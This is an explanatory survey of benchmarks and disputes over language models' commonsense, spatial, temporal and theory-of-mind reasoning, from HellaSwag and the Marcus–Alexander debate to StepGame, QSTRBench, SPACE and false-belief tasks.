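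Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, examined a sample of HellaSwag items in 2022 and reported errors in 36% of them, including ungrammatical text and wrong endings that made at least as much sense as the one marked correct. Yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on the benchmark. If both figures are roughly right, either most of the errors are harmless, or models have become good at picking the marked ending even when a reader could not defend it. A high score is good evidence of commonsense reasoning only in the first case.

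*What the HellaSwag?* (2025), by Pavel Chizhov and colleagues, tested models with the opening of each item removed or replaced by meaningless placeholder text, leaving only the four endings to choose from. More than 65% of the models' choices stayed the same, whereas random guessing would have repeated the earlier choice about 25% of the time. For most items, then, the endings alone were enough to determine the choice. Much of a HellaSwag score may therefore reflect how natural an ending sounds, which every language model learns to judge in training. The 65% figure does not measure accuracy, because an unchanged choice can still be wrong. Chizhov and colleagues released a cleaned subset, GoldenSwag, for testers who want to keep using the format.

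The Winograd schemas, which experts had written by hand, stayed difficult for language models only a little longer. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Marcus, Morgenstern and two colleagues acknowledged that models had scored above 90% on them, but did not accept that the models therefore had common sense.

### Marcus and Davis test GPT-3

Multiple-choice items test whether a model can recognise a sensible answer. Marcus and Davis wanted to see what GPT-3 would produce unaided, so they wrote the beginnings of short stories and had it continue them. OpenAI had not given them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a researcher who had it, ran the prompts for them in August 2020. Marcus and Davis drew on the results in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*, which argued that the program had little grasp of the world it wrote about.

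Some of GPT-3's continuations defied common sense. In one story, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half and removing the top. Other continuations were sensible. When a sack of potatoes lay on top of the flour, GPT-3 wrote that you needed to move the potatoes.

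Marcus and Davis ran about 80 distinct prompts a total of 157 times. They graded the continuations themselves and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, meaning nearly right or barely possible. They ran almost every prompt at two settings. At temperature 0, GPT-3 always picks the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability, while the other setting allows some randomness. The setting could change the grade. For example, GPT-3 gave the child's birthplace as Barcelona at temperature 0 and as Tokyo at the other setting.

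Marcus and Davis warned readers against treating GPT-3's 45% success rate on their prompts as a measure of its commonsense. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and wrote that the collection was not a benchmark. They had made the prompts difficult on purpose. They had also tried them first on the game AI Dungeon, which ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled well without recording how many there were. Several of the remaining prompts were near-duplicates. The success rate therefore could not be generalized to other prompts. The individual failures are still informative, because even one absurd continuation shows that GPT-3 could go wrong on an ordinary situation.

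### The dispute over larger models

In June 2022, Alexander (2022) used the prompts in *My Bet* to argue about the future of such models. He described a cycle in which a company releases a model, a critic (usually Marcus) finds simple tasks it fails, and a bigger model of the same kind then succeeds at them. He gave a later version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. Of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the later version got four clearly right, and Alexander gave it half a point for a fifth, about a lawyer who considers going to court in a bathing suit.

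In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) responded by rerunning the full set, this time with 80 prompts at one setting.

| | Runs | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

The newer version strayed off topic less often and made subtler mistakes, but under strict marking it scored only five points higher, which could easily be luck with so few runs. It also did worse on some questions. Asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. In a question about a child whose mother was in Barcelona, the newer version said the child was born in an aeroplane.

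Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had seen a larger change because he retried only prompts that the old version had failed, so he could find improvement but not decline. The 2020 records support their explanation. Two of his four clear successes were the prompts about the dining table and a glass of lemonade stirred with a cigarette, and the original GPT-3 had already answered both acceptably at the other setting. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from retrying prompts on a system whose answers vary.

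The two sides also disagreed about what a failure means. Marcus (2022), in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, accepted that the chance of a right answer to any given prompt had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He attributed the rise to more text and saw no sign of the internal model of the world that he thought was missing. On this view a repaired example proves little, because anyone can make a new one of the same type. Old examples could also still cause failures. Many people were then adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts because it raised GPT-3's scores on some tests. Davis tried the line with an example that he and Marcus had used before, and GPT-3 still failed on his first try. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born.

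Alexander thought that the prompts caused some of the failures. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus would count as an error, since people in Trenton, New Jersey, mostly speak English. But an American writing in English rarely mentions being fluent in English, so "Spanish" is a reasonable guess at the next word. When Alexander asked for the likely first language of somebody from Trenton, the model answered English. His objection is fair for the Trenton prompt, but it doesn't explain the grape juice failure, since no ordinary reading of that story ends in death.

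Alexander also doubted that a model of the world is something a mind either has or lacks. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against 63% for GPT-3, and asked whether she had such a model. One child is a small sample, but the comparison exposes a gap in Marcus's argument, which needs to explain why a child's mistakes are compatible with understanding and a program's are not. Alexander argued only that GPT-3 had done better than the smaller GPT-2 and that nothing so far ruled out continued improvement. He put the chance that a larger system of the same kind could reason like a brain at close to 50%.

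Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4 he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. But he gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on such questions, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) tested GPT-4, released in March 2023, on the 15 prompts quoted in Alexander's essay, not the full set of 80, and reports that it answered all 15 correctly. The prompts had been public for up to three years by then, so they might have been in its training data (contamination). GPT-3 had raised similar suspicions. A tester quoted in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) found that a question about a meaningless correlation, which had earlier produced a series of absurd replies, now got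 the same sensible answer every time. In 2022 Alexander tried to rule this out by pairing each prompt with a similar one of his own, and found no sign that the original prompts had received special treatment. A reader of the GPT-4 post reworded a couple of the prompts and GPT-4 did just as well, which is encouraging but weak evidence against contamination.

So Alexander was right that the particular failures would soon go away, which Marcus had not really denied. The 15 prompts could not decide the larger question of whether the models had acquired a general understanding or covered more cases. (Alexander later won a different bet, made in June 2022 with one of his readers, on whether AI could draw pictures to complicated instructions by June 2025. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the specifics and disputed the wider conclusion. The bet was about images and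 has little bearing on commonsense in text.)

### Easy questions that mislead models

One reader of the GPT-4 post suggested that if some class of problems stays hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing. SimpleBench, an attempt at such a benchmark, has just over 200 questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Its makers chose questions that people without special training answer better than the leading models do.

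In one of its published examples, someone drops ice cubes into a frying pan minute by minute while an egg is cooking. The question gives enough numbers to set up an equation, then asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The realistic answer is none, because they have melted. A model trained on thousands of school word problems is likely to start solving the equation.

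According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question on the benchmark has six options, so guessing scores about 17%, and the reported score is an average over five runs. The standard prompt describes the model as always picking "the most realistic answer". This is a hint, so a model that does well with it might still be misled by the same trick when a user gives no warning.

Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. Models started far behind but caught up quickly. An early version of SimpleBench's page listed OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, at 41.7%. Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks benchmark records, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable had taken the lead by June 2026. The latest figures come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard made on 8 September 2026.

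| Model or group | Score (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 | Tabbit |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5 | Tabbit |
| Nine people | 83.7 | SimpleBench |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 | Tabbit |
| Claude Fable | 81.9 | SimpleBench |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.6 | Doroshenko |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4 | SimpleBench |
| o1-preview | 41.7 | SimpleBench |

The September scores may not be accurate. Tabbit labels them unverified because it could not recheck the original, and according to the introduction on SimpleBench's page, which may be older, people still outperform every model. Even if the scores are accurate, they do not put models clearly above people. Tabbit reports that each of the nine participants answered 25 questions. With only 225 answers in all, chance alone could move the human average by about five points in either direction, which is more than the models' three-point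 lead. The safest conclusion is that the best models of 2026 perform about as well as a small group of adults on questions that earlier models failed.

Whether this fulfils Alexander's forecast depends on the standard. A model that scores 86.6% still misses about one question in seven, which is hardly "few or no" errors, but the nine people missed about one in six. Some of the misses, by both the model and the people, could be due to questions with debatable answers. The leaderboard combines all the questions into one score, so it does not show whether a model's remaining mistakes come from the spatial and temporal questions, the social ones or the verbal tricks.

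## Testing spatial and temporal reasoning

Spatial reasoning means working out where things are, which way they face and how to get from one to another. Temporal reasoning means working out when events happen, in what order and for how long. Getting a separate score for either one requires tests made for it. Many of these tests state some relations between objects or events and ask which other relations follow.

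Each capability covers several kinds of problem, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. The items in this table are invented.

| Kind of problem | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Space: relations | A is north of B and C is east of B. Where is C, seen from A? | South-east |
| Space: change of viewpoint | You face north with the church on your right, then turn to face south. On which side is the church? | Left |
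| Space: mental rotation | Which letter do you get by giving "p" half a turn on the page? | d |
| Space: navigation | You walk three blocks north, two east and three south. What is the shortest way back? | Two blocks west |
| Time: order | Ana left after Ben, and Ben left after Carl. Who left first? | Carl |
| Time: duration | Which usually takes longer, a holiday or a walk? | A holiday |
| Time: frequency | Do office workers usually eat lunch once an hour or once a day? | Once a day |
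| Time: date arithmetic | What date is ten days after 25 February 2027? | 7 March 2027 |
| Time: facts that change | Mo was treasurer from 2015 to 2018 and Lin from 2019 to 2022. Who was treasurer in 2020? | Lin |

### Combining relations

The first item in the table can be solved with coordinates. If B is at (0, 0), then A, which is north of B, can be placed at (0, 1), and C, which is east of B, at (1, 0). Subtracting A's position from C's gives (1, −1), so C is one step east and one step south of A, or south-east. Working out how two things are related from their relations to a third is called composition.

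The distances make no difference in this example, but they often do. Suppose A is north-east of B and C is south-east of B. C must be further south than A, but depending on how far each is from B, it could be south-east, due south or south-west of A. The correct answer is the set of all three directions.

The same thing happens with time. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen published an interval algebra, a system for reasoning about events that have a beginning and an end. It has 13 relations. One is "equal". The other 12 are the six below and their converses, which describe the same situations from the other event's side:

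- X is **before** Y: X ends, and Y begins some time later.
- X **meets** Y: X ends at the moment Y begins.
- X **overlaps** Y: X begins first, and ends after Y has begun but before Y ends.
- X **starts** Y: they begin together, and X ends first.
- X is **during** Y: X begins after Y and ends before it.
- X **finishes** Y: X begins after Y, and they end together.

Suppose that A is before B, and B is during C. For example, you finish breakfast (A) before a phone call (B), and the call comes in the middle of a thunderstorm (C). Breakfast ended before the call began, and the call ended before the storm did, so breakfast ended before the storm. But nobody has told you when the storm began, which leaves five possibilities:

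1. Breakfast was over before the storm began (before).
2. The storm began at the moment breakfast ended (meets).
3. The storm began partway through breakfast (overlaps).
4. Breakfast and the storm began together (starts).
5. The storm had already begun when you sat down to breakfast (during).

The other eight relations are impossible because in each of them breakfast ends at the same time as the storm or later. The correct answer is the whole set of five. A model that answers only "before" leaves out the other four possible relations.

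Items like this have two advantages over the commonsense benchmarks. A program can compute the correct answers, so the answer key does not depend on someone's judgement of which ending sounds more sensible. Guessing is also nearly useless, because 13 relations can form 8,191 non-empty sets (2^13 − 1).

### Adding steps

A tester can make composition harder by chaining more relations together. *StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) does this with a program that arranges up to 11 objects in a chain and gives each neighbouring pair one of eight directions at random. The program turns each link into a sentence, using templates written by paid members of the public. For example, "J is at O's 6 o'clock" means that J is below O. The program then shuffles the sentences and adds a question about how two of the objects are related. The possible answers are the eight directions and "overlap", so random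 guessing scores about 11%.

The number of possible items grows so quickly with each added link that few are likely to appear in both the training and the test data. There are 10,400 possible items with one link and more than 23 million with two, before counting different wordings. Shi and colleagues found that in one spatial task of bAbI, an older benchmark, 80% of the test items had the same question and relevant sentences as training items.

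StepGame treats each stated relation between two objects as a step of fixed length on a grid, so each question has exactly one answer. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) criticises this design for limiting the problems' complexity. For example, if A is north-east of B and C is south-east of B, C must be directly south of A under StepGame's rules. Without fixed distances, C could also be south-west or south-east of A.

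The original benchmark also contained mistakes. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that 14 of the benchmark's 214 templates described the wrong relation or left out an object. Some put an object on the left when it should have been on the right. Longer chains use more sentences, so the share of items with at least one faulty sentence rose from 8% with one link to 54% with ten, even without distracting facts. These errors therefore caused part of any drop in accuracy on longer chains.

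Li and colleagues corrected the data and tested three OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some chain lengths. Each length had 100 items for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but only 20 for GPT-4, so differences of ten or even twenty points between GPT-4's scores may be due to chance.

| Model and method | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
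| GPT-3 (Davinci) | 77 | 42 | 21 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62 | 43 | 30 | 29 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| GPT-4, told to work step by step | – | 80 | 75 | 85 | 65 |
| GPT-4, also searching for the right chain | – | – | 85 | 90 | 95 |

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-3 translate each sentence into a simple relation, such as "above(Y, I)", and used a logic program to combine the relations. Together, GPT-3 and the program answered 998 of 1,000 questions correctly. GPT-3 could therefore interpret the individual sentences, and its errors arose when it had to combine them.

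The step-by-step prompt had GPT-4 find a sentence about the current object, restate it as a plain direction and add the matching step to a pair of coordinates. On problems with ten links, this raised its score from 5 correct answers out of 20 to 13. When GPT-4 also compared possible next objects and abandoned dead ends, it got 19 right. Because the prompt supplied the method, GPT-4 only had to keep a list in order and add small numbers, so the higher scores are weaker evidence that it would have found a method by itself.

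A StepGame question about a ten-link chain also rarely takes ten steps to answer. The two objects in the question are picked at random, so they are on average only four links apart, and just one of the 55 possible pairs is at opposite ends of the chain. A later dataset, DecompSR (2025), fixed some of StepGame's faults and extended the chains to 100 steps. Cohn and Blackwell (2026) report in *QSTRBench* that every model tested on DecompSR did worse as the number of steps rose.

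Using a logic program does not remove the problem, because the model still has to translate every sentence correctly. If it has a 99% chance of translating each sentence correctly, independently of the others, it has only about a 37% chance of translating a 100-sentence description without error (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

Each step in a chained item depends on the result of the previous one, which makes the item harder in a way that bundling ten separate sums does not. Some of the extra difficulty still comes from keeping track of a long list, so it is useful to report accuracy at each length. A model that fails at two steps probably can't combine directions reliably, whereas one that fails only at fifty may just be losing track of the steps.

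### Regions, directions and intervals

Anthony Cohn and Robert Blackwell, of the University of Leeds and the Alan Turing Institute, have tested language models on formal systems like Allen's. Such a system, called a calculus, has a fixed list of relations, exactly one of which holds between any two things, and rules for combining the relations. RCC-8, a calculus for regions, has eight relations. Two regions can be apart, touch at the edge, partly overlap or be identical. In the other four relations, one region lies inside the other, with or without touching its edge, and either region can be the inner one.

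Cohn and Blackwell's *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (2024) lists models' answers to each combination. In one question, region x is apart from y, and y is apart from z, so all eight relations between x and z remain possible. For example, two fields that are both away from a lake may be the same field. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only that x and z are apart, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, listed all eight relations.

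Cohn and Blackwell's QSTRBench covers nine calculi, including Allen's algebra, RCC-8 and systems for compass directions. Of its 1,806 questions, 1,602 ask for a composition. Another 102 ask for a converse, such as the relation of y to x when x is inside y. The remaining 102 ask for a relation's neighbours, the relations that could come next if the objects gradually moved or changed shape. For example, two regions that are apart must touch before they can overlap. Only exactly correct answers get credit, so a model that lists four of the five relations in the breakfast example gets none.

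Scores rose very quickly, from 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 92% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, at a high reasoning setting. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, but its results show how well some of these tests can still distinguish strong models. It got every compass question right in all three runs and missed only two or three of the 195 questions on Allen's algebra. The hardest calculus has 22 relations between regions that may have hollows, including cases where one region lies in another's hollow without overlapping it. GPT-5.2 scored 78% on this calculus but answered only 67% of the questions correctly in all three runs.

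The settings greatly affected the results. GPT-5.1 scored 22%, although GPT-5 had scored 90% three months earlier. GPT-5.1's reasoning length was set automatically, and it produced an average of 24 tokens per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5. Cohn and Blackwell suspect that OpenAI was still refining the mechanism that sets this length. The 22% therefore measures how GPT-5.1 performed with hardly any reasoning, and is a poor guide to how it could perform if it reasoned for longer.

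### Separating reasoning from recall and logic

A text-based question may test recall more than reasoning, for example if it asks whether Edinburgh is north of London. To separate the two, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) used two sets of questions in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*. The first mostly tests recall of facts about directions. The second is generated from templates that vary the direction, the means of travel and whether the text is about "I", "you" or someone else. It might ask where the river is if you are cycling west along its north bank. The answer is south, whichever way you are cycling.

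In a sequel, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) gave the template questions to 28 models. Even the models trained to reason at length before answering did not reliably answer all of them. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro later answered every question about the formal compass calculus in QSTRBench correctly. Those questions define each direction and state the relations, while the everyday template questions require the model to work out the relations from a description.

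Many papers and textbooks discuss RCC-8 and Allen's algebra, so a model could have learned their composition tables in training. As another check on recall, Cohn and Blackwell made some versions of QSTRBench that omit the name of the calculus and replace the names of its relations with made-up seven-letter words. A program generated these words from letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice* and rejected any too close to a real English word. The prompt still defined each relation in ordinary language. A model that had been relying on the familiar names should score lower on these versions.

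Cohn and Blackwell tried the full range of versions on OpenAI's o1:

- With no definitions at all, o1 still answered 81% of the RCC-8 questions correctly. It must have learned a good deal about the calculus in training, so an ordinary score could owe much to recall.
- With the usual names attached to the wrong definitions, it scored 80%. A model reciting the published tables would have failed here, so o1 was using the definitions in the prompt.
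- With invented names and definitions in words, accuracy across the calculi was generally about the same as with the real names.
- With invented names and small diagrams made of typed characters instead of definitions, accuracy on RCC-8 fell to 53%.

The results suggest that o1 could reason from definitions and did not rely only on recall. The fall in the last version is harder to explain. Without familiar names or descriptions, o1 had to rely on the diagrams, and it may have misread them before it began to reason.

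Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *Test of Time*, took a similar approach to facts that change with time. A model's training data may include who led a country in 1995, so a right answer doesn't show that the model can compare dates. Part of *Test of Time* therefore uses artificial facts, and another part uses real facts with the names disguised. In an item of this style, a model might be told that E4 held post R7 from 1991 to 1995 and E9 held it from 1996 to 2001, then asked who held it in 1998. Separate questions test arithmetic with times and dates. According to Cohn and Blackwell's summary, the models' success depended heavily on how many facts there were, how they were connected and in what order they appeared. The order should make no difference, since it doesn't change the correct answer.

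Invented names prevent a model from relying on recall, but it can still answer some spatial questions without any grasp of space. "A is left of B and B is left of C" has the same logical form as "A is richer than B and B is richer than C", so the same logic solves both. Existing logic programs can answer every question in QSTRBench once somebody has translated it into their notation. High scores on such questions support the claim that a model can reason from stated rules about space or time. They are much weaker evidence that it can picture a scene, let alone that it has anything like an internal map. Testing for such a map requires different methods.

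Questions about neighbouring relations were the hardest type for most models, but this is not good evidence of a specific weakness in spatial imagination. These questions seem closer to picturing because they are about gradual movement. However, one of the calculi defines neighbours by counting differences between tables of symbols, which needs no imagination, and GPT-5.2 made about as many mistakes on its neighbour questions (10) as on those for RCC-8 (11).

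### Everyday time and whole stories

Some questions about time depend mainly on knowledge. *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) introduced MC-TACO, a benchmark that tests five kinds of everyday knowledge about time, including how long events last, how often they happen and in what order. The best systems of 2019 were about 20% behind people. The ADeLe researchers rated the benchmark's demands as low, so it is now most useful for checking that a model has this basic knowledge.

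Later benchmarks cover more kinds of problem. TRAM, by Yuqing Wang and Yun Zhao, covers the order, frequency and duration of events, as well as arithmetic with times. *TimeBench* (2023) separates symbolic problems, such as date calculations, from everyday knowledge and from reasoning about events. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that both found clear gaps between people and the language models of the time. Benchmarks like these need a separate score for each kind of problem, because a model that correctly answers how long a haircut takes may still get the number of days in February wrong.

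Other benchmarks focus on deduction about time. In *ChronoSense*, Islakoglu and Kalo (2025) turned Allen's relations into true-or-false questions about pairs of events and found that performance varied across relations. This format makes it easy to score each relation separately, with 500 test items apiece, but guessing scores 50% and the model never has to produce a set of possibilities. *LTLBench* (2024) generates problems in a formal logic of time and uses a checking program to find the answers. It controls the size and complexity of each problem, much as StepGame controls the length of a chain.

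A harder and more realistic task is to work out the timeline of an entire story. Sakhawat and colleagues wrote 360 passages, each with 8 to 78 events, and asked five current models to give the Allen relation between every pair of events. Few passages contain dates, so the models had to rely on tense and on words such as "while" and "earlier". The models included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, which are among the smaller and cheaper models of 2026.

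The best model, DeepSeek's, got 45% of the relations right. A program that always answers "before" would get 61%, because that is the correct relation for most pairs. Much of the shortfall was due to formatting. The models had to write their answers as a large grid, and the scoring program rejected any row with the wrong number of symbols. DeepSeek's faulty rows usually had one symbol too many or too few. When Sakhawat and colleagues recovered the answers that could still be matched to a pair of events, DeepSeek's score rose to about that of the "always before" program. On the answers it had given in the correct format, it was right 75% of the time.

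The program that always answers "before" is a poor substitute for a model despite its accuracy, because it never identifies any other relation. DeepSeek's model was fairly good at recognising that one event came before another and had some success when one took place inside another. All the models almost always missed partial overlaps. They did worst on flashbacks, where the later event appears first in the story.

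Longer stories were harder, as they were in StepGame. In stories with 8 to 15 events, DeepSeek's model gave almost all its answers in the correct format and got 82% of those right. With more than 40 events, it gave only a third of its answers in the correct format and got 69% of those right. The official answers for 32 of the 360 stories contradict themselves, so a model could lose marks on those stories despite reasoning correctly.

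GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on Allen's algebra does not conflict with these results, because Sakhawat and colleagues tested different models and their task included working out the relations from a story. A tester who wants to use a model to reconstruct events from witness statements should give more weight to the story test, because witnesses seldom say explicitly that one event overlapped another.

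### When the problem is in a picture

Some spatial tests need images, and a model may fail them because it misreads the image, even if its reasoning is sound. For example, it will get a puzzle wrong if it misreads which square contains a blue dot. One way to detect this is to present the same problem as both an image and text, then compare the scores.

Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, tested spatial reasoning with SPACE, a set of 15 tasks adapted from psychology and research on animals. Ten involve objects or small layouts, and five involve navigation. The text versions replace each picture with a grid of characters. Much stronger models have since replaced the 2024 models tested, so the differences between the picture and text versions are now more informative than the scores.

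In the picture version of the mental rotation test, the model sees a solid shape made of blocks and must find the same shape, rotated, among four options. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 33%, compared with 79% for people and 25% for guessing. It scored 42% on the text version, but comparing the two versions is unreliable because the text version uses flat shapes and simpler rotations. People also scored higher on the text version, at 90%. The comparison has the same flaw in two other tasks, and a task about the water level in a tilted container has no text version.

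The remaining six small-scale tasks match more closely. The table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results as percentages. Guessing scores 25% on the four tasks with human results, about 0% on the maze and about 33% on the treasure hunt.

| Task | Claude, image | Claude, text | People, image | People, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say where an object is from another viewpoint | 21.8 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
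| Find certain symbols in a crowded grid | 90.5 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Remember the order in which blocks light up | 56.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Combine two grids of dots by a rule | 48.0 | 91.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Find the way through a maze | 2.2 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Find treasures in boxes without losing track | 76.7 | 82.0 | – | – |

Claude's average over these six tasks was 49% with images and 71% with text, so the easier text versions of other tasks do not explain the gap. For remembering blocks and combining grids, Claude had nearly all the ability it needed and lost most of its marks because of the images. But in the maze task, it could see the whole maze in both versions and still failed nine times out of ten with text, which suggests that planning the route was itself a problem. The viewpoint task shows signs of both weaknesses, since text raised Claude's score from chance level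 to 50%, still well below people's scores.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also found that the models could understand the inputs and use them for non-spatial tasks, and concluded that the models lacked spatial cognition. The maze results support this conclusion, but Claude's high text scores for blocks and dots suggest that a model that can read an image well enough for one task may not read it accurately enough for another.

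The navigation tasks come in three versions, in which a model follows a tour of a building or maze through pictures from a walker's viewpoint, pictures of a map centred on the walker, or the same map in text. The model then does tasks such as pointing to a landmark or finding a shorter route. On the route tasks, a score of 100 means always reaching the goal by the shortest path. GPT-4o scored 6 at finding shortcuts with the walker's view, 26 with map pictures and 27 with map text. Most of the gain therefore came from not having to turn a walker's view into a map, and very little came from replacing pictures with text.

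GPT-4o was no better at pointing to landmarks when it received text instead of images. It scored 32% with the walker's view, 30% with map pictures and 29% with text, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. Poor vision can't explain a failure that persists in text. But the text format adds its own difficulty, because long sequences of character grids are hard to follow. People pointed correctly 83% of the time with map pictures and only 67% of the time with text. A low score can therefore reflect trouble reading the text or images rather than poor spatial reasoning.

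## Testing theory of mind

The viewpoint tasks in SPACE test whether a model can work out where things are from another position. Theory of mind tests also require it to work out what a person in that position knows or believes. People's beliefs can be wrong or out of date, so a model cannot answer reliably just by describing how things really are.

### False beliefs, hints and blunders

A **false-belief task** is a test in which the right answer requires tracking what someone wrongly believes. In the Sally-Anne story, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, so Sally will look in the basket. If Sally had stayed to watch, she would look in the box, and a model could give that answer from the marble's location without tracking her belief. Psychologists make the belief false so that where Sally thinks the marble is differs from where it actually is.

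The unexpected-contents task uses a misleading label instead of a moved object. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) includes a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but does not look inside. The model then completes two sentences. The first says that Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of. The correct completion is "popcorn", and this checks that the model has followed the story. The second says that she calls a friend to tell them what she has found a bag full of. The correct completion is "chocolate", because that is what she wrongly believes.

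Both tasks are about first-order beliefs, meaning what someone believes about the world. A second-order belief is about what another person believes. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on both kinds with ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories. In one story, Ella and Oliver are in the laundry, where some slippers are in a box. Ella leaves, and Oliver moves the slippers to a basket. Oliver will look for them in the basket, but Ella thinks he will look in the box, because she did not see him move them.

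Psychologists also needed tests that go beyond beliefs about objects. Several autistic people pass false-belief tasks, and most adults with Asperger's syndrome pass even the second-order kind, as *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* explains. Researchers therefore developed harder tests, many of them about what people mean by what they say:

- **Strange stories.** Ann's mother cooks her favourite meal, but Ann goes on watching television and doesn't thank her. Her mother says, "That's what I call politeness!" The respondent must say whether this is true and why she said it.
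- **Hinting.** A friend remarks that it is a bit hot while you are standing next to a closed window. She would like you to open it.
- **Faux pas.** Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will get some new ones. The respondent must recognise that Lisa said something hurtful and that she did not know the curtains were new.

### Control stories and a strict scoring rule

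A model might complete Sam's story correctly for the wrong reason. If "chocolate" appeared more often than "popcorn" in the story, the model could repeat the more frequent word. Kosinski therefore used each word the same number of times. A model might also be more likely to produce "chocolate" because the word is more common in its training data, or because people in stories like to talk about chocolate. To check for this, he swapped the contents and the label. A model that outputs "chocolate" regardless of the story will pass one version and fail the other.

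Swapping the words does not rule out every shortcut, because a model could always repeat the label or assume that the person in the story is mistaken. Kosinski added three true-belief controls, each nearly the same story but without the cause of the mistake. The table shows what Sam believes in each version.

| Story | Popcorn in the bag | Chocolate in the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Sam reads only the misleading label | Chocolate | Popcorn |
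| Sam looks inside before reading the label | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| The label is correct | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| A cousin tells Sam what is really inside | Popcorn | Chocolate |

A model that always answers "chocolate" gets Sam's belief right in four of the eight stories, as does one that always repeats the label. A model that assumes Sam is wrong gets two right. Naming the real contents is the most successful of these shortcuts, with six out of eight, or 75%, even though it never attributes a false belief to Sam. An average over the stories would therefore be a poor measure of theory of mind. Under Kosinski's rule, a model solves a task only if it completes both sentences correctly in all eight stories, which none of these shortcuts can do.

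The rule also heavily penalizes occasional mistakes. If a model gets each story right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve only 43% of the tasks (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). To solve 75% of them, it would need about 96.5% accuracy per story. But errors probably cluster, since a model that misreads one story about a bag may misread the next. A model with 90% accuracy per story would then solve more than 43% of the tasks.

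### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

Sap and colleagues concluded in October 2022 that GPT-3 lacked theory of mind. It answered at most 60% of ToMi's questions about beliefs correctly, while guessing between the object's two locations would give 50%. It got 90–100% of the factual questions right, so it had usually tracked where the objects were. With about four worked examples in the prompt, it tended to name the object's latest location, which is wrong when the question is about the belief of someone who missed the move.

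GPT-3 also scored 55% on Social IQa, the benchmark about everyday social situations, more than 30 points behind people. It often mixed up the people in a question. In one example, Aubrey earns extra money by looking after Tracy's children, and the model must say what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving up for a holiday, which Aubrey might want, instead of the correct answer, thanking Aubrey. Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones, and Sap and colleagues doubted that scale alone would solve the problem.

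Four months later, Kosinski's first report, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The original GPT-3 solved about 40% of his false-belief tasks, a version from January 2022 solved 70%, and one from November 2022 solved 90%. Newer models partly explain the difference from Sap and colleagues' results, but the stories also differed. ToMi inserts irrelevant sentences, such as one about somebody liking a pumpkin, to make its stories harder to solve by pattern matching. Kosinski's stories read more like ordinary prose, and he had not yet added true-belief controls.

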